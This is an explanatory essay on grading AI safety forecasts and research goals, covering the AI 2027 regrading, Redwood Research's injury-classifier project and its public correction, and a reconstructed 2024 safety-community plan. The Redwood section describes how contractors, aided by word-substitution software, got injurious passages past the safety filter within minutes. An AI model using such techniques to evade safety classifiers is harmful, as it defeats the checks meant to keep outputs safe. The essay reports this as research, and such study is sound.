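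After publication, the AI Futures Project changed another of its baselines by lowering its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. This made later progress look further behind the scenario. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) suggested that the change "arguably" made the grading unfairly harsh, but the harsher grade stayed in the published results.

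In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a pace of 70 to 90 percent, but the rise from 65 does not show that progress sped up by that much, because the list of measures had changed. They had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, as they announced, and had split one measure into two. A second score using the February list would have made the two dates comparable. They also reported their biggest error, about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, and wondered whether they should have chosen a "better operationalization", or a different way to measure it. That doubt may be justified, but they raised it after the measure gave a bad result, and they were right to report that result too.

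The non-numerical predictions are weaker evidence, because the people who wrote them also judged whether they had come true. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario almost sentence by sentence, with verdicts such as "seems fairly accurate". They corrected the scenario's lead for the top AI company from 3–9 months to 0–2, and a reader asked how they could grade this without saying which company was ahead. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, another reader pointed out that claims about AI's abilities were getting rigorous grades, while nobody could grade "the model was aligned" until something went badly wrong. Yearly updates on alignment have the same problem. Scorers can check whether a researcher released a method or reached a target on a test, but these are only indirect evidence that the method would keep a powerful AI safe.

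### Redwood's correction

An author can report every number accurately and still give the wrong impression of the result. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), at Redwood Research, built a filter for a language model that read three sentences of a story and suggested a fourth. The filter had to reject any suggestion in which somebody got hurt. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a powerful AI must never cause. The team originally aimed to build a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through.

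The team used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a system and then training the system on them. Contractors wrote passages containing injuries that the filter would miss, sometimes using software that recommended which words to replace. The team also set the filter to reject anything even slightly doubtful, so it rejected more than half of all suggestions.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
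|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted sentences with an injury, on ordinary stories | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Time for a contractor with the software to fool the filter | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The difference in the first row is too small to mean much, given the uncertainty in both figures. In a May 2022 post about the paper, Redwood reported that adversarial training had made the filter harder to fool without making it worse on ordinary stories, and presented this as progress towards safer AI. The numbers supported the claim about fooling the filter. But one reader asked whether the project had worked, because contractors still needed less than half an hour to fool it. Another thought the improvement was about a thousandfold, an easy mistake to make because 2.5 percent of the original data contained injuries and the final figure was 0.002 percent. Nearly all of that fall came from the strict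 setting, which the filter had before any adversarial training. A team member replied that he had hoped for more and wished the post had discussed the question.

On 17 September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. It stated the original aim and admitted that the team "fell well short of that target". Adversarial training had neither reduced failures on randomly chosen stories nor removed the most blatant failures. A team member took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the filter put the chance of an injury at 0.1 percent. Ziegler wrote that the tone of the May post had been "too positive" and that the team regretted the misleading impression. The team added a notice to the top of that post.

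The correction kept the figures in the table but compared them with the original aim, whereas the May post had mainly compared the filter with its own earlier version. A scorer who checked only whether the numbers were accurate would have found nothing wrong in May. Ziegler also did not claim to have shown that adversarial training cannot work, since the team might have done it badly. For example, most of the contractors' passages were borderline cases, so the filter had little practice with blatant ones.

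The team then moved to simpler tasks that a program could check automatically. A reader asked why it had not fixed the problems and continued instead of switching. Ziegler replied that fixing them would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that the team would learn more quickly from simpler tasks. Another reader praised the correction and later wrote that Redwood had not made a similar mistake since. This is only one reader's opinion, but it suggests that admitting an overstatement does not have to damage a group's reputation.

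### A plan reconstructed from memory

A plan that nobody wrote down at the time is much harder to score. *Have we already lost?*, an April 2026 essay on LessWrong, looks back at what its author calls "the plan" of the AI safety community in mid-2024. People would first buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise to pause under certain conditions. They would then build AI that could do useful research and find ways to control it. Finally, they would use that AI to solve the remaining technical and political problems. In practice, this meant supporting the AI company Anthropic, developing tests for dangerous abilities, improving safety methods for current models and preparing more ambitious research for AI to take over later.

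The essay gives its verdict in words, not a numerical score. Its author thinks that the community "did actually do the plan" to a large extent, but that "not everything went according to plan". The second part of *Have we already lost?* explains why the author has become more pessimistic about it. The reasons include failed policy efforts, faster AI progress than expected and ambitious research that did not succeed. But the author thinks that practical work on aligning current models has gone better than expected.

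These verdicts are compatible because they apply to different kinds of goal. The community met its activity goals by working hard on each approach, but it did not achieve several of the intended outcomes. A score of "mostly done" would be accurate but would omit most of what readers want to know.

The plan itself is also hard to establish, because the author describes it "as I understood it" two years earlier. A commenter replied that it was the plan of people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and that others had deliberately pursued different plans. Without a text from 2024, nobody can settle whose plan it was or how confident its supporters were. Scorers could ask several people involved to write down the plan separately, and look for grant applications and talks from that year. If the accounts differed, they should score each version or mark the goal as unknown.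 The essay is still useful because it records the author's present expectations in a dated text, so anyone can check them later.

### Three objections to scoring

Scoring may punish the few people who publish expectations. Wentworth has a table full of misses because he wrote down so many forecasts, while a researcher who publishes none has no misses to list. The starting list reduces this problem by including silent researchers too, marked "no checkable expectation", so that readers don't mistake a blank record for a perfect one. COMPare's rule also helps, because an author who openly revises a goal gets credit for reporting the change. Authors can also use their replies to correct a scorer's mistakes before they spread.

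But scorers cannot control how people use the results. A critic can quote Wentworth's missed deadline without its context, a risk that researchers avoid by never setting deadlines. Those who published the most expectations will also have the most entries to answer, which takes time. Scorers can reduce the harm by reporting results for groups of agendas instead of ranking individuals, though a determined reader could still make a ranking from the entries.

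Authors who know they will be scored may also choose activity goals, which are easy to meet. The procedure records the type of each goal before the scorers know the result, so they can publish an entry such as "met all four activity goals, set no outcome goals". Readers would then not mistake a safe list of promises for a successful year, but authors would still have no reason to set harder goals. They can also promise trivial outcomes, such as a lie detector that does slightly better than chance. At the third step, the extractors could deal with some of this by estimating the chance of success an informed person would have given each goal. Missing a goal with a 20 percent chance would then look quite different from missing one with a 90 percent chance. These estimates would be rough, and if funders looked only at the final percentage, authors would still do best by promising little.

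One objection is that early research cannot be specified in advance, and the *Annals* editors made a similar objection to COMPare. COMPare replied that researchers may change their outcomes if they declare the change. The same rule works for alignment research whenever the original goal was clear enough to compare with the new one. Scorers can also mark a goal that no longer makes sense as "unknown" instead of forcing a verdict.

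The procedure has no good way to score an entry when its author cannot state even a provisional goal. If 35 of 50 entries are scored as unknown, the range will be at least 70 percentage points wide, and the scorers should publish that range without picking a number in the middle. They also cannot tell from a vague post whether the subject was too unclear for anything more precise or the author did not try. They can ask the author what result would have led him or her to stop, but an answer given after the year ends is another reconstruction from memory.
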